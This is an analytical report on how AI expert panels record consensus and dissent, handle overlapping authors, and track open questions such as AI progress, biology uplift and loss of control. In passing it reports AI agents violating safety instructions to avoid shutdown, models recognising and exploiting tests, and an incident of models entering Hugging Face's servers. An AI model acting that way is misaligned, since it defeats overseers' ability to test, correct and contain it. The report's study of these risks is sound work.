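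This rule lets the writers work quickly. Bengio and colleagues finished the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then released early test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a chair's note before publication, without needing any government's approval. He called the results evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and admitted that until recently he had thought one of them out of reach. The rule also prevents a government from blocking the report by not taking part. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in 2024 and 2025 but does not appear in the 2026 list of countries, and the 2026 report was still published.

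Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI commit themselves to more, but how much more is unclear. According to the disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and members are not expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"; by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous". At the launch, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, co-chair Maria Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". If she meant that every member accepts the whole text, her description conflicts with the disclaimer.

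The disclaimer is easier to believe. Suppose a report contains 50 findings and each member has a 95% chance of accepting any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that a member accepts all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about three of the 40 members would accept every finding. Each finding would still have wide support, but readers could not tell which ones some members rejected.

Governments have much more control over the IPCC's summaries. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept without negotiating the wording. Delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can object to any change that contradicts the chapters. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. But delegates can also remove accurate material that embarrasses them. In Berlin in April 2014, they cut a summary's figures grouping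 countries' emissions by income, although those figures stayed in the longer report.

Bengio said at the UN launch that people who had seen this political wrangling had advised the UN to keep science and policy apart, according to the UN transcript. The UN Panel therefore assesses the evidence, while governments discuss what to do in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

A National Academies committee works in private, and the agency that pays for a study cannot change its findings. Members who reject part of the text can publish their reasons. In *Firearms and Violence* (2005), a committee concluded that the evidence did not show whether laws allowing more people to carry concealed guns raised or lowered crime. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, thought the evidence suggested that such laws reduced murders. The committee printed his dissent and its own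 reply, so readers could see which finding was in dispute and the arguments on each side.

An open statement commits its signatories to very little. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of several AI companies. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign, even if they wanted opposite policies. A list of signatures also doesn't show who read the statement and declined to sign.

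### The "Differing views" page

Bengio and his team included a page headed "Differing views" near the end of the May 2024 interim report. The chair and the secretariat had tried to reach consensus with the advisory panel. They sent the panel a near-final version and offered to note any remaining disagreement.

The only member on the page is Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who made two entries. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was too negative. He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess generative AI's effects on information, education and democracy, along with the regulations that could limit the harm. He also wanted them to cover human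 rights assessments before developers build and release a system, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a finding. But the contributors admitted to major disagreements, so having only two entries shows only that few people recorded their dissent. As described, the offer to do so went to members of the advisory panel, not to the writers or the senior advisers, who included Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Anyone who accepted had to object under their own name and country, late in the process, to a text that dozens of colleagues had worked on.

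The page is still useful because it lets readers check what happened to a request. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had narrowed their report to emerging risks and described it as a complement to assessments, including the UN Panel's, that address broader concerns such as human rights. The UN Panel's report has a chapter on human rights, information and democracy. Another body now covers much of what Seoighe asked for, though nothing shows that his objection was the reason.

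The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions include no such page. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said again that they still disagreed on several questions. Seoighe was again Ireland's nominee, but readers cannot tell whether he still thought the tone was too negative. The change fits the 2026 rule, since people who give only technical feedback have not been asked to agree, but governments now have to ask to find out where their own nominees disagreed.

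### When majorities contradict each other

Even if members state all their disagreements openly, voting may not produce a consistent text. Suppose Elena, Farid and Grete have to decide whether an AI system is dangerous. They agree that it is dangerous only if two premises are true: it is capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, and its safeguards fail to prevent this.

| | The capability exists | Safeguards fail | The system is dangerous |
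|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farid | Yes | No | No |
| Grete | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By two votes to one on each question, the panel would report that the capability exists, that the safeguards fail, and that the system is not dangerous. These findings are inconsistent, even though each expert's own answers are consistent.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002, Pettit and Christian List proved that a voting rule will sometimes give a contradictory or incomplete result if it treats all members alike, applies the same test to every statement and accepts any consistent set of opinions. A panel therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions or accept that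 such results will sometimes occur.

The group could vote only on the premises and work out the conclusion from them. It would then call the system dangerous, although two of its three members disagree. This makes sense if the members know more about the premises than about the overall question, and it gives readers a reason for the verdict. However, Farid might foresee that conclusion, which he believes is false, and deny that the capability exists just to block it. Whoever divides the question into premises also gains influence over the answer.

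If the panel voted only on the conclusion, a majority would call the system not dangerous, but for different reasons. Farid trusts the safeguards, while Grete thinks the system lacks the capability they are meant to stop. If a new test convinced Grete that the capability exists, or convinced Farid that the safeguards fail, the majority would switch to "dangerous".

Another option is to publish only statements that more than two thirds of the members accept. With two premises, this rules out a contradiction, but it can leave the panel without a verdict. In a panel of 40, for example, 27 members might accept each premise. If the 13 who reject one are all different people from the 13 who reject the other, 26 members would reject the conclusion. That is too few to publish "not dangerous", so the panel would publish both premises and no verdict. Readers would then draw the conclusion themselves,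 although 26 of the 40 members think it is wrong. With three premises, ruling out a contradiction would take a threshold of three quarters.

Replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Suppose each "yes" in the two premise columns means 90% and each "no" means 10%, and the experts estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail if the capability exists.

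Elena: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Farid: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

Grete: 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

The average of these three results is 33%. If the panel first averages the estimates for each premise, it gets about 63% for both premises, and multiplying the two averages gives 40%. The panel still has to choose between 33% and 40%, but a government would probably act the same way on either.

The most informative solution takes two sentences: "One member considers the system dangerous. Two do not, one because he trusts the safeguards and the other because she doubts that the capability exists." A ministry that reads this knows that the two members in the majority have different reasons, and that testing either reason could change the majority view.

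Panels that negotiate a text instead of voting may never notice how much their members disagree, because drafters can weaken a disputed conclusion until everyone accepts it. For example, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could all accept a sentence saying that a catastrophe "may" happen, even if some think it likely and others think it barely possible.

### What the climate panel left out

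A group can also reach agreement by leaving out the part it disagrees about. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. These figures did not allow for ice flowing even faster from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but computer models could not reproduce this, and the scientists had no agreed way of estimating how much faster the ice would flow.

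They did mention the omission, writing that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if this ice loss grew in line with temperature, and that they could not rule out a larger rise. But in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues argued that policymakers fix on the numbers. They wrote that the IPCC, by seeking consensus, had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from the extreme ones. Their main example was the West Antarctic ice sheet, because it holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres.

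The previous IPCC report, from 2001, had projected a sea-level rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Someone who compared only the figures in the two reports would have thought the danger had shrunk, although scientists had become less sure about the ice. Part of the difference came from changes in method, such as the end date. An engineer planning a sea wall needs to know about the worst plausible case, which the 2007 report described only in words.

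Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the group that wrote the 2007 report, defended it with several colleagues in the journal *Science*. The summary disclosed the gap, but the criticism is still fair, because the published range was probably narrower than the one many of the scientists would have given privately. A group that publishes only the numbers it can agree on may express more confidence than its members have.

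The demand for consensus was one of several causes. In 2001, IPCC authors had agreed that West Antarctica would add little to sea level this century, but new observations then undermined that view. For *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed participants and studied IPCC documents. They found that the way the IPCC chose its authors and divided them into writing groups had also made it harder to produce a new estimate.

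In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with later observations. They found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science, and had overestimated effects less often. They suggest that scientists value restraint and moderation, and therefore hesitate longer over an alarming result than over a reassuring one. Climate scientists also had reason to be careful because their opponents often accused them of alarmism.

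This is good evidence that expert assessments can err in one direction, but weaker evidence that consensus rules cause this, because scientists who value restraint will show it when they write alone too. Brysse and her colleagues also chose some of their cases because they seemed to fit, and describe their work as a starting point for further research.

Ressa described a similar pressure on the UN Panel. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. She concluded that the report was the floor of their concern and not the ceiling. This may be true of the dangers, but the need to agree would also tone down unusually optimistic claims about medicine or economic growth. It is therefore no reason to assume that every risk is greater than the Panel writes. Seoighe, for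 example, thought that the interim report had made the outlook seem too bleak.

### Why governments still want one text

Ministers usually cannot judge a dispute between specialists. If 40 experts each wrote their own report, every ministry could choose the one that suited it. A joint text gives governments that distrust one another a shared starting point. Agreement on that text means more when the experts come from many countries, and the UN Panel's members come from 37.

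Experts who have to persuade their colleagues also catch mistakes. Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The IPCC's worst known error was a claim, made without sound evidence in a long 2007 chapter, that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC had to withdraw it in 2010. The claim was not in the summary that governments had approved line by line. Closer scrutiny may have kept it out, although the summary was also much shorter and had less room for errors.

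Printing every objection also has drawbacks. One eccentric member could receive as much space as 39 colleagues. A company that disliked a finding would need only one dissenter, who might already be on its payroll, to claim that the science is unsettled. When nearly all the evidence supports one conclusion, a page of objections can mislead the public more than leaving them out would.

These are good reasons to publish a joint text, but the experts can publish one without hiding their disagreements. A panel can agree that its members hold different views and agree on how to describe those views.

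### Publishing ranges and minority views

Oppenheimer and O'Neill's group wanted the IPCC to describe the range of views among its authors, especially where they disagreed, in both the summary and the chapters. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that lead authors document that they had considered a range of scientific viewpoints, and that senior authors and review editors check that properly documented alternative views had received due consideration.

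The IPCC's 2021 report shows that even line-by-line approval leaves room for extreme possibilities. For a future with very high emissions, the report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because the ice sheets were too poorly understood. This gave engineers planning sea walls a figure for the bad case that delegates from nearly 200 governments had accepted.

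An AI body could treat minority views in a similar way. To keep out vague complaints, it could ask dissenters to identify the sentence they reject, propose another wording, cite their evidence and say what would change their minds. It should also print how many members share the view, so that readers don't overestimate its support, and allow the majority a reply of the same length. It could count, but not name, members who would face trouble at home for dissenting.

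The UN Panel attributes the contrast between American and Danish employment data to different institutions. An invented minority note on this view might read: "Six of the 40 members would write that the data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because the American and Danish studies used different measures. They would accept the Panel's wording if the American method, applied to Denmark, also found no fall." The note is short, shows economists which study to carry out, and gives a company nothing to use against the rest of the report.

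Such notes would not record disagreements about the report's tone or coverage, which are often disagreements about values. Seoighe's two entries were of this kind. A panel could print these disagreements separately so that readers do not mistake a complaint about emphasis for a dispute about the evidence.

### The joint paper of September 2026

A group that chooses its own members can agree more easily, and can also recommend policies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses what would happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. An *intelligence explosion* would squeeze years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη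 νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their companies.

The evidence is recent and incomplete. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It also reports that OpenAI's systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Neither result shows whether the remaining work can be automated, or whether automating it would speed up progress as much as the paper suggests is possible.

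People with quite different expectations can sign a text like this because of its wording. The three phrases in the table come from GovAI's summary.

| Wording | What a signatory accepts | What a signatory can still believe |
|---|---|---|
| "Preliminary evidence suggests" that automation could radically accelerate AI progress | Some evidence points this way | It will probably not happen |
| "Some experts think" that full automation could come within the next few years | Such experts exist | They are wrong |
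| Policymakers "should urgently prioritize" oversight, ways to slow AI down, and preparation | The danger is great enough to justify action now | The chance of it is anywhere from small to very large |

The hedges also allow statements that seem to conflict. According to InfoCom, the paper acknowledges that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns from research could slow or prevent an explosion. In GovAI's summary, however, the feedback from better AI systems could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. Both statements can be true because each is only about what could happen, but a minister learns little from them about which outcome is more likely.

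The recommendations are much firmer than the forecasts, which can be reasonable because a small chance of a very large harm can justify a precaution. But some of the measures are far more burdensome than others. Requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated would be a small burden. A speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which GovAI lists as an option, could delay useful medicines and would need other countries to cooperate. An author who puts the chance of an explosion at 3% might support the reporting rule and oppose the speed limit. Readers would learn more if each of the 22 gave a probability and marked the measures they supported.

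The names on the paper do not show how the field is divided. Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. His absence is not a recorded dissent, since he may not have been invited or may have declined for reasons other than disagreement. But a group of volunteers has no reason to include its strongest critics, and readers of the news coverage may not realise this. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, accurately introduced the authors as some of AI's top minds, but others of similar standing disagree with them.

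### When the same people agree twice

The Safety Report, the UN report and the September paper share contributors, so a government that finds the same warning in all three may wrongly think that three groups reached it separately. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the body behind the UN report, and signed the paper. Six more of the paper's 22 authors have had named roles in at least one edition of the Safety Report: Hinton, Dawn Song, Sam Manning, Girish Sastry, Tom Davidson and Sören Mindermann. Chan and Anton Korinek were informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

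At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members have also worked on the Safety Report: Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Hoda Heidari. Ravindran was India's nominee on the report's advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Heidari was in the writing group for both.

The sources overlap as well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the 2026 Safety Report twice in its references, as numbers 10 and 21, so a count of reference numbers would include the same document twice. The panel cites entry 10 on what is driving progress in AI, and entry 21 on the misuse of open models and on how far safety depends on the goodwill of developers.

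Suppose a government thinks a finding is as likely to be true as false, and a careful report is four times as likely to endorse the finding if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the probability to 80%. A second endorsement, from a report with its own evidence, raises it to 94%. If the second report relied on the first, its endorsement may add nothing, in which case the probability should stay at 80%.

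The same reasoning applies inside a panel whose members rely on the same papers. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average estimate is as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Correlation between errors | 40 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
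| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured the correlation among AI experts, and it must vary from one question to another. But even if it is 0.1, adding 60 people to a panel of 40 is equivalent to adding only one independent opinion. A panel gains more from a few members with different training and data than from many who resemble its current members. Large panels still have other advantages, such as covering more subjects and representing more countries.

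Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few people know the subject well enough and the two bodies try not to duplicate each other's work. To make the overlap visible, each could list the members it shares with the other, cite original studies instead of the other's report, and mark the findings that both take from the same source. For a few important questions, such as whether AI research is speeding itself up, the UN Panel could ask members who have never worked on the Safety Report to assess the evidence before reading its findings. If they reached the same answer as the Safety Report, a government would have good reason to count theirs as a second opinion.

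## Checking earlier lists against what was learned later

Later evidence can test a report better than a second report by some of the same people can. Experts have assessed general-purpose AI often enough since May 2024 that readers can take a question an early report left open and check whether it has since been answered.

Evidence may answer a question or only narrow it. Writers may also reword a question, so that an answer to the new version does not answer the old one, or drop it because their scope has changed. Some questions become harder to answer. Each section of Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report includes updates since the previous edition, but the report's table of contents lists no page that tracks each gap from one edition to the next.

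### The pace of progress

| Source | Wording on the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Capabilities may advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" |
| Bengio and colleagues, January 2025 | Advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" |
| *First Key Update*, October 2025 | Capabilities kept improving, largely through techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training |
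| *Second Key Update*, November 2025 | Dealt with safeguards and risk management instead |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | By 2030, progress could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically" |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Recent progress has been "rapid, and in some areas accelerating" |

The Key Updates are short reports that Bengio's team published between the full editions. Researchers learned a lot about the past between May 2024 and February 2026, but the wording about the future hardly changed.

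The testing organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, succeeds half the time on 60-minute tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, does so on 320-minute tasks. A correction in March lowered METR's recent values by up to 20%, but they still show an increase. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard and reported that AI agents could reliably complete tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

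Progress on software tasks, then, had not slowed by early 2026. The experts who thought in May 2024 that a slowdown was by far the most likely course could still be right, because the interim report gave no date for it, and a slowdown that began in 2027 would fit their view. Progress may also look slower in ordinary work than in METR's figures, since leading systems still failed at counting objects in an image and at recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

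In 2024, the experts disagreed mainly about whether developers could keep improving AI by using more computing power and data and refining existing methods, or whether they needed new breakthroughs. Much of the later improvement came from training models to write out intermediate steps and letting them use more computing power on each problem. Because nobody had said beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, one side can call this a refinement and the other a breakthrough, and both may claim to have been right even if they agree about everything that happened.

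One forecast in the early reports does have a deadline. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. Eight months later, they put the figure at roughly 100 times, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. Researchers will soon be able to check the 2026 forecast, if developers disclose the figures or outsiders can estimate them.

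How AI will progress by 2030 remains open. The February 2026 report includes four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to accelerating improvement. A panel could make such scenarios easier to check by adding numbers. The UN Panel cites a doubling of task length every four to seven months, or 1.7 to 3 doublings a year. A panel might call less than one doubling a year a slowdown, one to four a continuation, and more than four an acceleration.

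It would also need a measure that stays reliable until 2030. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A panel that relied only on this measure would soon be unable to tell continued progress from an acceleration.

### Help for novices in the laboratory

In May 2024, Bengio and his contributors found no strong evidence that AI systems helped people develop biological weapons. The limited studies had compared AI with the internet as a source of information, and none had tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work. A footnote added that statistical significance might be a poor measure of the risk, and that it was hard to say how much extra help would be dangerous.

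By January 2025, models did much better on written tests. OpenAI had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium", but had not assessed how useful the model was to novices. In an unusually good entry that named the missing study, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had published an evaluation of novices doing laboratory work with AI instructions, and that the credibility of the risk was therefore "an area of substantial debate". They also noted that some evaluators counted any member of the public as a novice, while others used the term for people with a degree in the subject.

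That study appeared in February 2026, too late for the Safety Report published the same month. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues describe a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. They registered their plan in advance and assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model a procedure used in virus research. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

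The primary outcome was completing the whole procedure. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

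The results are too imprecise to conclude that AI made no difference. The interval includes a fall of a quarter and a rise to more than two and a half times the original rate. The estimate for the primary outcome is just as imprecise, because so few people in either group succeeded. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with AI to 7 points more, enough to double the rate. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. Measuring how far each person got is cheaper than running a trial that large, and it tells researchers more.

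The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave a very large benefit, and it shows that strong results on written tests may not carry over to a laboratory. But developers have since released more capable models, and the trial cannot show how much those help. In July 2026, the UN Panel still listed the size of this risk among its evidence gaps.

The trial does not show that the companies that added safeguards in 2025 were wrong to do so. They had to decide before anyone had the result, and its interval would not have ruled out meaningful help anyway.

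### Loss of control

In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. In January 2025, they adopted the present definition, which requires only that "one or more" systems escape control. A single escaped system that nobody could shut down would meet the second definition but perhaps not the first. An expert whose estimate rose between the two editions might have been reacting only to the new wording.

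The assessment of existing systems changed more gradually. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called the risk from these systems negligible. In 2025, they reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but also that some had begun to show rudimentary versions of them. In February 2026, they again wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities, and added that the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

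The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put more emphasis on whether systems follow instructions. It wrote in July 2026 that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that "evidence is accumulating" of AI agents violating instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The Panel released its report on 1 July, before OpenAI confirmed what had happened in the incident in which its models entered Hugging Face's servers. The report's stronger wording therefore can't be taken as a response to the incident. The February report is older, so neither text shows how the experts interpret what happened.

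When they do assess it, they can start from two parts of the 2025 edition. The first is its definition of loss of control, which the incident did not meet, however serious it was, as long as OpenAI could still shut its models down. The second is a list of ten capabilities, including hacking, deception and the ability to copy itself, that might in some combination let AI undermine human control. The incident is evidence about some of these, and it comes from outside a laboratory experiment on loss of control. But Bengio and colleagues wrote that experts did not know which combination would be enough, and listed the analysis needed to find out among the gaps. More incidents will not show which combination is enough unless somebody does that analysis.

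The same edition connects this question to the pace of progress. The writers thought AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out. The statement is useful because new evidence about pace should change a reader's view of the danger, but they did not say how fast "extremely rapid" is. After more than a year of task lengths doubling every four to seven months, two readers could still disagree about whether progress has been that fast.

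### Questions that split, grew or disappeared

The table follows four other subjects through the same editions.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | What happened to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Models seemed unable to carry out attacks that need many steps and long planning | Models could do tasks of low and medium complexity | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a competition; criminals and state-linked groups were using AI | Largely answered for what AI can do; still open for whether attackers or defenders gain more |
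| Safety tests before release | Tests often missed hazards | Tests missed faults that appeared only in real use | Testing had become harder, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them | The gap grew |
| Environment | Short section, with a promise of more | Fuller section; energy use showed no clear sign of slowing | Outside the scope | Dropped without an answer |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | No section of its own | New section; early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking | Added |

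The entry on cyberattacks shows why a panel should split broad questions. Researchers learned a great deal in two years, but the summary question about attackers and defenders remained as uncertain as before, so a reader who followed only that question would have missed nearly all of the findings.

More research does not always shorten a list of open questions. In safety testing, the models changed in a way that made the old methods less reliable, so researchers could know less about a new model than earlier researchers had known about an older one.

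Bengio promised in a note at the end of the interim report that the next one would say more about the environment and the global "AI divide", the unequal ability of countries to benefit from AI. Each subject had its own section in the January 2025 report, but neither has one in 2026. The stated change of scope can explain the missing section on the environment. However, the contents list alone does not show where to find the latest assessment, and a line naming the UN Panel's chapter on environmental effects would have been enough to direct readers to it.

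### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts with dates are easier to check than lists of open questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the short-term questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
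|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of difficult mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. How badly this reflects on them depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be only about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

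But the results are not independent, because the same improvements in AI raised all the scores. If the four events were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The results would then count as one large surprise instead of four. They are good evidence that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they are not enough to measure either group's calibration.

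Moving all the forecasters' AI predictions to earlier dates would be a crude correction. They had predicted test scores, and society may react to AI more slowly than the scores rise. They were also too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate every technology. The Institute also found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

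The Institute's newer expert panel has had less time to build a record, and some of its questions run to 2030 or beyond. In 2026, the Institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was again substantially underestimating progress. A panel that uses these forecasts should print the experts' record beside them, separately for test scores, adoption and effects on society, so that readers do not assume an error on one subject applies to the others.

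### Keeping a record of each question

Tracing a question through several reports takes hours, and much of that work would be unnecessary if the writers kept a public record. The record is needed more when the writers change, because new writers may not know why their predecessors phrased a gap as they did. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the first two editions of the Safety Report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the third.

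Here is what an entry on the biology question could look like.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much do current AI models change the rate at which novices complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks? |
| First listed | May 2024, as help with practical laboratory work |
| What would close it | A randomised trial with models less than a year old, in which the 95% interval excludes either no benefit or a doubling of the success rate |
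| Latest evidence | Hong and colleagues, February 2026; models from mid-2025; interval from 0.74 to 2.62 times the success rate |
| Status in October 2026 | Narrowed |
| Reason | The interval includes both no benefit and a doubling, and the models are more than a year old |
| Next review | When a trial of newer models reports, or in February 2027 at the latest |

Under this rule, the trial would have left the question open even if developers had released nothing since. If the interval excluded both no benefit and a doubling, we could conclude that AI helps, but less than twofold. Choosing a doubling as the limit is a value judgement, and governments might prefer a lower limit.

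This example has a serious weakness: the rule for closing the gap was written after the result, when anyone writing it can choose a limit that produces the status they want. A panel should therefore publish the rule when it first lists the gap, and keep the old version visible if it later changes the rule. Someone who did not write the entry should decide whether the evidence meets the rule.

Some questions do not allow such a precise rule. No single study will settle how likely a loss of control is, and if a panel made up a numerical test, researchers might focus on whatever was easy to measure. The panel can still commit to reviewing its assessment after certain findings, for example if an AI system kept running for a week after its developer tried to shut it down. That would not prove that a catastrophe was likely, but the panel could not then repeat its old wording without comment.

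When a panel rewords a question, it should say whether earlier answers still apply, which takes only a sentence. When it drops a question, it should say just as briefly whether evidence answered it, another body took it over, or the panel cut it for space.

### How often to update

Both full editions of the Safety Report came out about two months after their evidence cutoff. By the time a new annual edition comes out, the newest evidence in the old one is therefore about 14 months old. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow in that time if it doubled every four to seven months, and how much publishing more often would help.

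| Time between reports | Age of the newest evidence just before the next report | Growth in task length in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 4 to 11 times |
| 6 months | 8 months | 2.2 to 4 times |
| 3 months | 5 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1.3 to 1.7 times |

Going from annual to six-monthly reports makes a large difference, but going from quarterly to monthly makes less of one because writing and review would still take two months. Monthly reports would also leave experts little time for anything else. These figures apply only to what AI can do. Evidence on jobs accumulates over years, so quarterly updates on jobs could mislead readers by presenting ordinary fluctuations as news.

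An annual report is best for weighing a whole subject and for questions that cut across chapters, because a large group of experts has time to check it, while interim updates are best for facts that change quickly. Bengio's team began its Key Updates because it thought a single annual report could not keep up with AI. The first update, published in October 2025, covered AI's gold-medal score in mathematics and the new safeguards against biological misuse nearly four months before the full edition came out. But short updates have little room for anything except new developments, so a reader who relies on them may not notice that an old question is still unanswered.

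Thematic briefs suit questions that need depth or events that need prompt coverage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to keep updating its report during the year and to publish briefs as developments arise. It could cover the Hugging Face incident in a brief instead of waiting for the next annual report. The drawback is that a dramatic incident will usually get a brief before a slow change in how children learn does.

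In a *living systematic review*, medical researchers keep searching for new studies, often every month, and add relevant ones as they appear. In *Living systematic review* (2017), Julian Elliott and colleagues recommend this only if the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion.

The question of laboratory help for novices would meet all three conditions while new trials are under way. The share of internet crime that is AI-related matters too, but if no agency is collecting the data, a monthly search will find nothing. The panel would do better to ask a government to collect it. For loss of control, the panel could review new incidents and tests every few months, and ask its members for new estimates once a year or after an event they had named in advance.
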